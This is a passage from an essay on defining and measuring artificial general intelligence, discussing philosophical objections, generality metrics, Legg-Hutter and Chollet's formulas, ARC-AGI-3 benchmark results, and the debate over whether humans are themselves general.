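| Expert level | Gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several domains, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers. Evidence for the first tier comes from other researchers at the University of California San Diego, who had found a year earlier that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. Chen and colleagues do not require the third tier for AGI, since few people reach it.

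The expert tier is well above what an ordinary adult can do, so this case differs from the weak all-round mind that Yudkowsky imagined. The models that Chen and colleagues describe are expert at some things and have gaps elsewhere. The two arguments support each other only on the claim that a gap does not by itself disqualify a system.

The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues defend this view. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for physical abilities as a bias towards humans. Story replies that their starting definition was itself based on humans. The argument would be more consistent if it dropped that definition and relied on breadth and depth alone, but then its conclusion would have to drop "human-level"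 as well.

Chen and colleagues' answer on errors is also incomplete. They point out that people, too, have false memories and assert them confidently. Another commenter at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can usually say which questions they are less sure about, and expects their mistakes to be among those, whereas a language model's mistakes are much harder to predict. A general intelligence can make mistakes, as people do, but that doesn't make every pattern of mistakes acceptable. A system that fails unpredictably on easy questions has less depth than its best answers suggest.

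### The look-up table

Chen and colleagues defend their use of tests by pointing to how people judge each other. People infer a friend's understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside the friend's head. Chen and colleagues think people should judge machines the same way.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects that behaviour alone can never settle the question. A large enough look-up table could store a reply to every possible typed input. It would pass any typed test, and in Maudlin's view it would have no intelligence, although its programmers would. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, now known as a "Blockhead", in 1981. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin replies at Daily Nous that its size is irrelevant, because the example concerns what intelligence is.

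Maudlin also argues that information about how an answer was produced is evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that someone had been putting convincing fake fruit on the shelves. Similarly, a good answer from a person without a phone is strong evidence of intelligence because everyone knows roughly what produced it. The same answer from a machine that engineers built and trained on human text is weaker evidence, and he thinks that taking this into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

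Experimental evidence counts against the suggestion that people ordinarily go by behaviour alone. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught participants a simple programming language, then showed them pairs of maze-solving robots together with the programs that controlled them. In some pairs both robots took the same steps and hit the same wall, but one program would have solved many more mazes than the other. Across three tasks with 598 people, participants tended to prefer programs that were shorter or that would work on more mazes, even when the robots behaved identically. The experiments measured what people value in a program, which is not quite the same as what intelligence is.

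In principle, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any criticism that requires a system to work in a particular way. They say that if a test lets the wrong systems through, people should improve the test. But no improvement could exclude a table that already holds the right answer to every question, so Maudlin is right on that point. In practice, they accept much of what Maudlin says and treat the origin of an answer as evidence. They note that a person who passes a law exam can usually handle many related tasks, but that a model's training may fit it narrowly to the questions on the exam.

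Whether language models resemble a look-up table is then a factual question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that look-up tables typically return only what someone has put in, and that an ordinary table would have to be infinitely long to match a productive system. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews research on how models compute their answers internally, and concludes that the findings make the Blockhead picture "increasingly untenable". Maudlin is right that people should consider evidence about the inner workings of these models, but if this conclusion is right, that evidence counts against his comparison.

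It doesn't follow that they think as people do. Maudlin attributes intelligence to others when they seem to do something "appropriately similar" to what he does, and he would more readily attribute it to a silicon alien than to a machine, because the alien would presumably have evolved. But evolution is only indirect evidence about how a mind works. If researchers could see directly that a machine was forming general rules and applying them to new problems, it would matter much less that it came from a laboratory.

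Some critics make a weaker version of the objection, that models can fill gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) answers that this distinction is hard to apply, because text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the range of the training examples in some respect. The contributor also points to models that pick up a new pattern within a single conversation, which is hard to describe as filling gaps. Testing models on unfamiliar tasks is more informative than arguing over whether they only fill gaps.

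### Does general intelligence need goals of its own?

Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form independent goals or act without a prompt, but say that intelligence requires neither. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks they dismiss the requirement much too quickly. Conner argues that it is at least plausible that a general intelligence must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them flexibly. If that is plausible, the comparison with an oracle merely assumes that this view is false.

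A commenter at Leiter Reports argues that general intelligence involves coping with new and open-ended situations, where nobody has specified the task, so the system must decide for itself what is worth doing. If a user has to make that choice, then in the commenter's view the system is a very versatile tool and the general intelligence belongs to the user.

This argument confuses forming intermediate goals with deciding what to pursue in the first place. Suppose someone asks an assistant to arrange a trip, and the assistant discovers that the airport is closed. It now has to set itself the goal of finding another route. An assistant that could not do this would handle unfamiliar situations badly, so the ability to form intermediate goals does seem necessary. But the assistant need not have thought of going on the trip, since a human assistant who worked only on request would still be intelligent.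 Another contributor to Leiter Reports cites research in which models appear to plan ahead, set subgoals and return to an earlier one after reaching a dead end. The contributor also suggests that companies deliberately avoid building models that develop unpredictable goals of their own.

Conner's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of how briefly Chen and colleagues argue, but it supports a narrower requirement than he proposes. A general system must be able to work out what a new task involves, but this requirement does not concern where the task came from.

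### A reasonable use of the word, and what it leaves out

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski similarly argues that it would be "goalpost-moving" to deny that GPT-4 is AGI, since researchers adopted the term to distinguish their work from narrow AI and GPT-4 is clearly not narrow. He also claims that GPT-4 does at least as well as a randomly chosen person on most tasks that people can describe and complete in text. Most people can't write a coherent series of novels or carry out a large engineering project, two failings that critics often cite against GPT-4.

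Another commenter accepted this as a reasonable reading of the words but replied that it misses the property that matters. The commenter argued that people changed the world because they are capable of technological progress without any obvious limit, including progress towards minds greater than their own, and that GPT-4 lacked this capability, however well it compared with a random person. A reply, apparently Demski's own, agreed that the distinction was important but preferred to call a system with that capability "transformative AI".

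This is a substantial concession, because it allows that a system could deserve the name AGI without having the effects many people expect. But it does little to support the ordinary-person standard. An ordinary adult who can drive, cook and plan a holiday does not produce unlimited technological progress alone. Such progress takes many people generations, and specialists do much of the work. A machine might contribute to it without being able to drive, and matching an ordinary adult at everything might not be enough to contribute much.

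### Where to put the floor

If a system can be general while performing worse than people, the definition of generality needs a limit to keep it from admitting almost anything. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) offers the best starting point, a measure under which an agent is fully general if it can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low.

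To calculate this, they plot the share of tasks an agent solves, ψ(*h*), at each difficulty, *h*. The area under the curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. They also calculate *M*, the area under the curve of *h* × ψ(*h*), which is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. The agent's spread is √(2*M* − Ψ²), and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary systems, with difficulty running from 0 to 10.

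| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task up to difficulty 4, and none above it | 4 | 0 | Infinite |
| 40% of tasks at every difficulty | 4 | 4.9 | 0.20 |
| Only tasks above difficulty 6 | 4 | 6.9 | 0.14 |
| Every task up to difficulty 0.1, and none above it | 0.1 | 0 | Infinite |

The first three systems are equally capable but differ greatly in generality. Capability and generality also vary separately in real test results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave mazes to 496 people and found almost no correlation between the two (0.03). On a test of completing letter sequences, two simple programs were highly capable but less general than most of the 48 people tested, because the programs solved some hard sequences and missed easy ones that followed a different pattern.

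Under this measure, separating generality from level does not automatically make today's models general, because a system that proves difficult theorems but fails at trivial tasks gets a low score. The score depends heavily on how testers rate difficulty, though. Driving is easy for most adults but requires a great deal of computation. If testers rate tasks by how hard people find them, they are again using humans as the standard. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would rather use features of the task itself, such as the resources needed to solve it, but nobody has such a scale for all tasks.

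The last row of the table shows why generality alone cannot serve as a floor. On this measure, a system that can do only the easiest tasks is as general as one that can do much harder ones. The score also depends on which tasks the testers include, so a program that is useless at everything except chess problems could be perfectly general across those. A floor therefore needs both a minimum level of performance and a minimum breadth of tasks. Morris and colleagues' "Emerging" category offers one possible level, starting at the performance of an unskilled person.

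A more suitable minimum standard for a below-human intelligence would be solving most of the easy problems in many unrelated domains. The builders should not know the problems in advance or have to rebuild the system for each new domain. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe showed why this matters with a program of about 960 lines that reached the average human score on some IQ tests, although it could handle only a few standard types of question. The practical lesson of Maudlin's table is that testers should also look for signs that the system is retrieving stored answers.

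This floor excludes calculators, graphics chips, the IQ program and MIRI's Kludge AI. It also excludes a machine that only proves theorems, however well, but allows one that drives badly and handles many other domains. GPT-4 is a borderline case. It could attempt easy problems in many subjects, but Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for on-the-spot reasoning or for storing long-term memories. Whether it passes depends on whether "domains" means subjects, such as law and chemistry, or mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory.

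The number of domains will be somewhat arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues accept for any threshold. The rule against rebuilding is harder to define. One system might do a new kind of task after reading a sentence of instructions, another after three examples, and another only after months of further training on millions of examples. At some point along that range, engineers are giving the system a new ability rather than using one it already had.

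## The case for judging how well a system learns

A system that picks up a new task from one sentence of instructions learns better than one that needs months of further training, even if both end up equally good at the task. Some researchers think AGI is about this difference in learning ability. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, says it is about "not knowing how to do something" and then figuring it out, as opposed to "knowing how to do lots of things". Nilsson similarly asked for teachable machines.

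Byrnes's example of something AI could not yet do was to found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Nobody can fully prepare for that, because the founder has to discover what customers want, which suppliers are reliable and why the first product isn't selling. Critics reply that hardly any people could do it either, but their objection is to how much of this ability AGI requires. Byrnes could require much less and still hold that AGI is about figuring things out.

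### A score across every possible environment

Legg and Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007. They imagine an agent that receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to find out as it goes. Its intelligence, written Υ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. The environments are all those that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand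 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

A simple case shows why a high score requires learning. Suppose an agent presses a left or right button 100 times. In one environment each left press earns 0.01, and in another each right press does. No fixed sequence of presses can do well in both. An agent that always presses left, for example, earns 1 in the first environment and nothing in the second. An agent that tries left once, and then stays or switches according to the result, earns 1 in the first and 0.99 in the second.

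The formula does not mention people, and no score marks the point at which an agent becomes an AGI. People, dogs and chess programs would all fall on the same scale. Anyone using the scale to decide whether AGI exists would have to choose a cut-off, and the theory gives no reason to put it at the human level or anywhere else.

Researchers can only approximate the score, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. The AGI Society points to one attempt, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's "Anytime Universal Intelligence Test", which generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents of very different speeds and abilities.

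The measure also doesn't account for where an agent's success comes from. An engineer could work out good strategies for the simplest thousand environments and store them in the agent. This would raise the agent's score without making it better at learning.

### Skill gained from experience

Chollet addressed this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can buy almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so skill alone says little about intelligence. He defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Leaving out some weights, his formula is an average, over a range of tasks, of

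(skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is how much of a task's solution the system already had when it started. Experience is the relevant information it picks up while practising. Difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the practice showed. If the simplest solution to the practice problems also solves the test, the difficulty is close to zero and the system earns almost no credit, however well it does. Chollet defines these quantities using program lengths, so his measure is as hard to calculate exactly as Legg and Hutter's.

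One system might have 1,000 skills and need 10,000 trials to learn another, while a second has only 10 skills but needs 5 trials for each new one. If the new skills are equally difficult and equally unfamiliar to both, the second system learns 2,000 times as efficiently. It catches up after 4,950 trials, when it has learned 990 new skills and the first system is about halfway to its next one. After 50,000 trials, the first system has 1,005 skills and the second has 10,010.

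Someone who needs one of the original 1,000 skills today should still choose the first system. Comparing numbers of trials can also be misleading if the trials take different amounts of time. The first system learns a new skill in under three hours if it runs one trial a second in a simulator, while the second takes five days if it runs one trial a day. The second system also has to remember what it learns, or it will never have more than about 10 skills at once.

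### Games without instructions

Chollet released the first ARC-AGI benchmark with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. A harder version followed in 2025. Both became less useful as tests of learning because developers could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This suggests that the model had trained on ARC-style puzzles.

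The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, and relied only on basic concepts, such as the idea that objects persist, bounce and can be inside one another. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. They made the private games harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

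The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to set the human baseline. Ten people who had never seen the game before tried each candidate for up to half an hour. The designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten completed every level. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

An AI system's score on each level depends on how many actions it takes compared with the baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the total and the first is worth a fifteenth. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system can think for any length of time before each one.

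The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this is only true collectively. A game could qualify even if eight of its ten testers failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. A system with a full score has therefore done much better than a typical person.

### From under 1% to 100%

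No leading model reached 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The next models also scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results on 55 private games, for the standard test setup and for one adapted to the features of each company's models.

| Model | Result published | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
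|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the later figures, except the 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not name the setup, but its scores for the other two models match their adapted scores.

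Differences in memory explain most of the gap between the columns. In the standard setup, the software discards a model's private reasoning after every move. The model keeps a record of its moves and any notes it wrote, but loses the oldest part when the record grows too long. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was in effect working out the game again on each turn. When its researchers retained the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

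ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats all companies' models alike, The Decoder reports. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Equal treatment is a good reason to use the standard setup for ranking models, and the choice affects the ranking, since Fable 5.2 leads under one setup and GPT-6.2 Astra under the other. But the adapted setup is the fairer comparison with people, because no human tester had to forget their thoughts after every move. It also contains no hints about the games and uses features that OpenAI already had in its ordinary products.

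Setups that people design for particular games can also raise a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score on a further game stayed at 0%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This brought Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to 99% on the public games without changing the models. Some of the credit for such a score belongs to the people who told the model to work like a physicist, so the foundation keeps these results off its official leaderboard.

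### What a full score is evidence of

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even when they succeeded. Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it made up as it went along, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next.

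This is strong evidence against a claim in the foundation's launch paper. *ARC-AGI-3* describes AI reasoning as tied to subjects that the model already knows well and in which it can check its answers exactly, and treats this as a key reason why the models of March 2026 fell short of AGI. Yet six months later a model was solving nearly all of the games, which require almost no subject knowledge and show a player very little about its progress beyond which level it has reached.

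Part of the rise may come from training on similar puzzles. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public and could have trained it on puzzles like them, though nothing shows that it trained on the actual games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did only about as well as Fable 5 and Kimi K3, though it had a much larger lead over them on ARC-AGI-3. If developers did train their models this way, Chollet's formula would count the training as prior knowledge and lower the result. The ARC-AGI-3 score cannot account for such training, because it counts only the actions a model takes in the game. The designers therefore have to make the private games so unfamiliar that such training helps little.

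Counting actions also leaves out how much money and computing a system uses. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the system, but it matters less in judging whether the system is general, because a person who solves a new puzzle after an hour's thought has still figured it out.

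ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. It said at launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most of the world. Marcus (2026) agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, the next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas.

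The warning follows from ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A set of short puzzle games covers a tiny part of that. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, the definition measures systems against humans, but it compares their ability to learn rather than the skills they already have. In one way it is stricter than the usual human standard, because the skills a human can acquire include surgery and violin-making, which most adults never learn.

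### Children and chess players

Language models need far more text than children do. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the early teens, while developers have trained large models on more than 10 trillion, about 100,000 times as many. Children also take in years of sights and sounds that a word count leaves out, and they inherit some of what they need from evolution. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store a library of text. On Chollet's view, a system that needs so much more experience to reach a given level of skill is less intelligent.

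Chen and colleagues, who hold that current models are generally intelligent, reply that a slow learner can become as good at chess as a fast one. They are right about chess, since a grandmaster isn't rated lower for needing ten extra years of practice, and slow training doesn't show that the resulting skill is fake.

It is a weaker reply to Byrnes, who is asking how well a system would handle a new game. Suppose a tournament's organisers announce that bishops will now move like knights. The two players were equally strong under the old rules, but the one who learned faster will probably adapt sooner.

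The comparison with children also mixes two kinds of learning. Training a model from scratch takes trillions of words, but a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in a conversation. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than people did. Those people were adults with decades of experience, so it seems fair to compare them with a model that has finished its training. By that comparison, the best models are no longer inefficient, at least on short and self-contained problems. The objection is still serious for skills that a model cannot pick up during use, because developers then have to train it further, which again takes large amounts of data.

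### A fast learner that forgets

A language model normally keeps nothing it learns in a session unless other software saves it. ARC-AGI-3 tests memory only from one level to the next, within a game that takes most people a few minutes. A system could get a full score without remembering anything from one game to the next.

A system that can learn almost nothing new could still be flexible. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. He could still hold a conversation and solve problems, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. It would be very odd to say he had lost his general intelligence. He was a little like a trained language model, in that he had a large store of old knowledge and could still reason, but could add almost nothing to what he knew.

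Yet forgetting limits what a system can figure out as well as how long it stays useful. The fast learner from the earlier example needs five trials for each new skill. If it loses everything after a session of 500 trials, it can learn at most 100 skills before it has to start again. It could never do a job that depends on 101 new skills that build on one another, however many sessions it had. Most skilled human work takes months or years to learn, so ARC Prize's definition rules this system out. Byrnes's company founder would reach the same limit within days.

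Written notes are one remedy. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a single graphics card and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the programs it can reuse. The files remain when the model's working text fills up and has to be cleared. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, and nobody trained the model on the test games.

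A system that relies on notes loses whatever it doesn't write down. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 62.7% when it had to rely on its own notes and 98.6% when it also kept its reasoning, so the notes left out a good deal even within one game. Perhaps better note-taking will close this gap, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% in the standard setup suggests that models are improving at it. But an experienced salesperson's sense of which customers are about to leave is much harder to write down than a rule such as "the red block moves when the blue one does", and people usually acquire that sort of judgement over many months of work.

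To test lasting memory directly, whether it is inside the model or in files, researchers could give a system a new kind of job, repeat the job a month later, and count how many trials the system needs the second time. They could then set a harder job that builds on the first. A system that started from scratch each time would be good at figuring things out, but only things that fit into a single session.

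## The objection that people are not general either

Most of the standards described so far measure AI against people. Legg's minimal AGI has to do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, and ARC Prize's AGI has to learn as efficiently as people do. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this is a mistake because people are not general either. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "AGI" a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized".

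LeCun also co-wrote the fullest statement of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, so they are good at those tasks and bad at most others. They rarely notice this because it is hard to imagine tasks outside one's own abilities. Chess seems harder than walking, for example, but it turned out to be much easier for computers.

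People usually call humans general either because an educated adult can do a wide range of things or because humanity as a whole can train someone for almost any job, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both reasons are circular, since people are bound to cover a range of tasks that was based on what people do.

Their main example is less convincing than this charge of circularity. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but programmers can now write a much stronger program fairly easily, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. This is true, but it concerns his level of skill, and someone who can learn chess, medicine and plumbing has a broad range of abilities even if machines are better at all three.

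### Tasks that no person can learn

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a better example from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected it through a device that shuffled the fibres, always in the same way. All the information would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring for vision relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A learning program that didn't rely on this would do equally well with or without the shuffling, though it would need more data to learn from ordinary images than one that did.

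Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. Computer programs can already tell a patient's age, sex and smoking status from a picture of the retina, or recover a password from the sound of typing, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do either. People therefore fail his definition, and a machine that only matched them would fail it too. Since an AGI would have to be able to learn everything learnable, he concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

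Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but almost nothing could satisfy that definition taken literally. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code and, if it is a good one, is practically impossible to reverse. Someone could choose a long random text, publish its code, and write a trivial program that stores the text. That program could output the text that produced the code, and no other mind could, however intelligent. Yampolskiy can exclude this case because he limits an AGI's range to what an agent can learn efficiently. But he then accepts that a general mind need not be able to do everything, so the question becomes how much it must be able to learn.

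Yudkowsky concludes that no mind is perfectly general, but that people can learn far more domains than chimpanzees can. A word for that difference is useful even though the difference is one of degree.

Yampolskiy's examples also hold only if people work without computers. Nobody can tell from looking at a retina whether a person smokes, but people built a program that can. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly argues that people with computers, or in organisations, come closer to general intelligence than individuals do. If tools count, what people can do grows with every invention, so it is not a fixed quantity and can't serve as a natural unit.

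### The no-free-lunch theorems

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. Imagine someone tosses a fair coin for each day of the year and writes the results on a calendar. Seeing every entry up to 30 June does not help anyone guess the entry for 1 July. If all the entries so far are heads, one person may expect another head and someone else a tail, but across all possible calendars each will be right half the time. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this. If every possible pattern of answers is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen.

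The same holds for search methods. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of looking for the lowest point in a landscape. Across all conceivable landscapes, going downhill does worse than going uphill as often as it does better, even though it seems the obviously better method. A method does well only when it suits the problems that people use it on.

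Goldfeder and colleagues infer from the "no free lunch" theorems that no AI could be good at every computable task, and that a specialist will normally beat a generalist with the same resources. Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, citing the theorems as proof that general intelligence does not exist.

These arguments are weak because almost all of the "possible problems" in the theorems are noise. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that when problems are equally likely, search methods perform equally well on average exactly when shuffling the answers to any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because nearby points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the heights would produce a jumble of spikes unlike any real landscape. Igel and Toussaint report that problems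 encountered in practice are unlikely to meet the condition either.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the same point about learning. A pattern is learnable to the extent that a short program can reproduce it. Hardly any random data can be compressed in this way, and fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. Real data is much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of figures on airline delays, advertising clicks and other subjects, rearranged them as if they were pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for vision. The networks learned the true answers much more readily than random ones, although the tables were nothing like photographs. Different fields evidently share enough structure for one kind of learner to work in many of them, and Goldblum and colleagues note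 that a single type of neural network, the transformer, has replaced specialised methods in one field after another.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet with a series of coin-tossing examples in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance, which is perfect for one particular coin and useless for most others. A second follows Laplace's rule, under which the chance of heads is

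(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 151/227, or about two-thirds, and in time it will learn the bias of any coin. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule only learns that heads has a one-third chance, whereas a person sees the pattern and predicts each toss. Laplace's rule is therefore more general than the fixed guess, and a person is more general than Laplace's rule, though none of them can predict a fair coin. Yudkowsky adds an idealised predictor that could learn any sequence generated by a short enough program, which would be more general than a person. These comparisons make sense even if no predictor is perfectly general, and they don't need the human level as a unit.

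Wolpert would object to dismissing the theorems altogether. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, but he points out that denying this does not tell anyone which method to use. We also need a reason to think the method suits the world, and finding one is the old philosophical problem of why the past is a guide to the future. The problem is real, but it affects every learner. As Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* observes, an argument from these theorems against machine intelligence would also rule out the human brain, which plainly works. The theorems show that every successful learner relies on assumptions about the world, but not that each field needs its own learner.

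### General or universal?

The argument became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universal intelligence would do well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepts that nothing finite can do this, and that any real system has to specialise somewhat in what it is learning. He calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This is true of a Turing machine, the idealised computer Alan Turing described in 1936, and Hassabis considers human brains and the largest AI models approximate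 Turing machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. But this argument has the same limit as the no-free-lunch theorems. Nearly all of those functions are noise with nothing to learn, so the number that people can't handle is a poor measure of how general people are.

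Hassabis's criterion is flawed in a different way, because it is too broad. With enough storage and time, an ordinary laptop can run any program that any other computer can. Nobody calls the laptop generally intelligent for that, because someone still has to work out which program to run.

Hassabis was more persuasive about chess. LeCun had said that "we suck" at it, and Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but nobody evolved to design airliners. If the range includes that task because some evolved ability turned out to be useful for it, then the range is very wide, and "specialised" is a misleading word for people's abilities.

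LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about AI systems than about the word "general". At Davos in January 2026, both said that AI systems were still far from human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). LeCun also expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* says that such a machine would meet most people's definition of AGI.

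### Seven failed definitions and a replacement

Goldfeder and colleagues say a useful definition of AGI must be consistent, by which they mean that it describes something truly general. It must also be feasible and let people measure progress towards it. They reject all seven definitions they examine.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
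| Outperform humans at most economically valuable work (credited to Morris and colleagues) | Not consistent | Covers only work with economic value |
| Hassabis: do almost any cognitive task that humans can | Not consistent | Centres on humans and omits physical tasks |
| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Not consistent | Chollet calls human cognition general only in a limited sense |
| Morris and colleagues: wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Needs too many ready-made skills for finite resources |
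| Legg and Hutter: achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | No finite system can be strong in all computable environments |
| OpenAI: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The same OpenAI wording appears twice, once under the name of Morris and colleagues, who had discussed it as OpenAI's.

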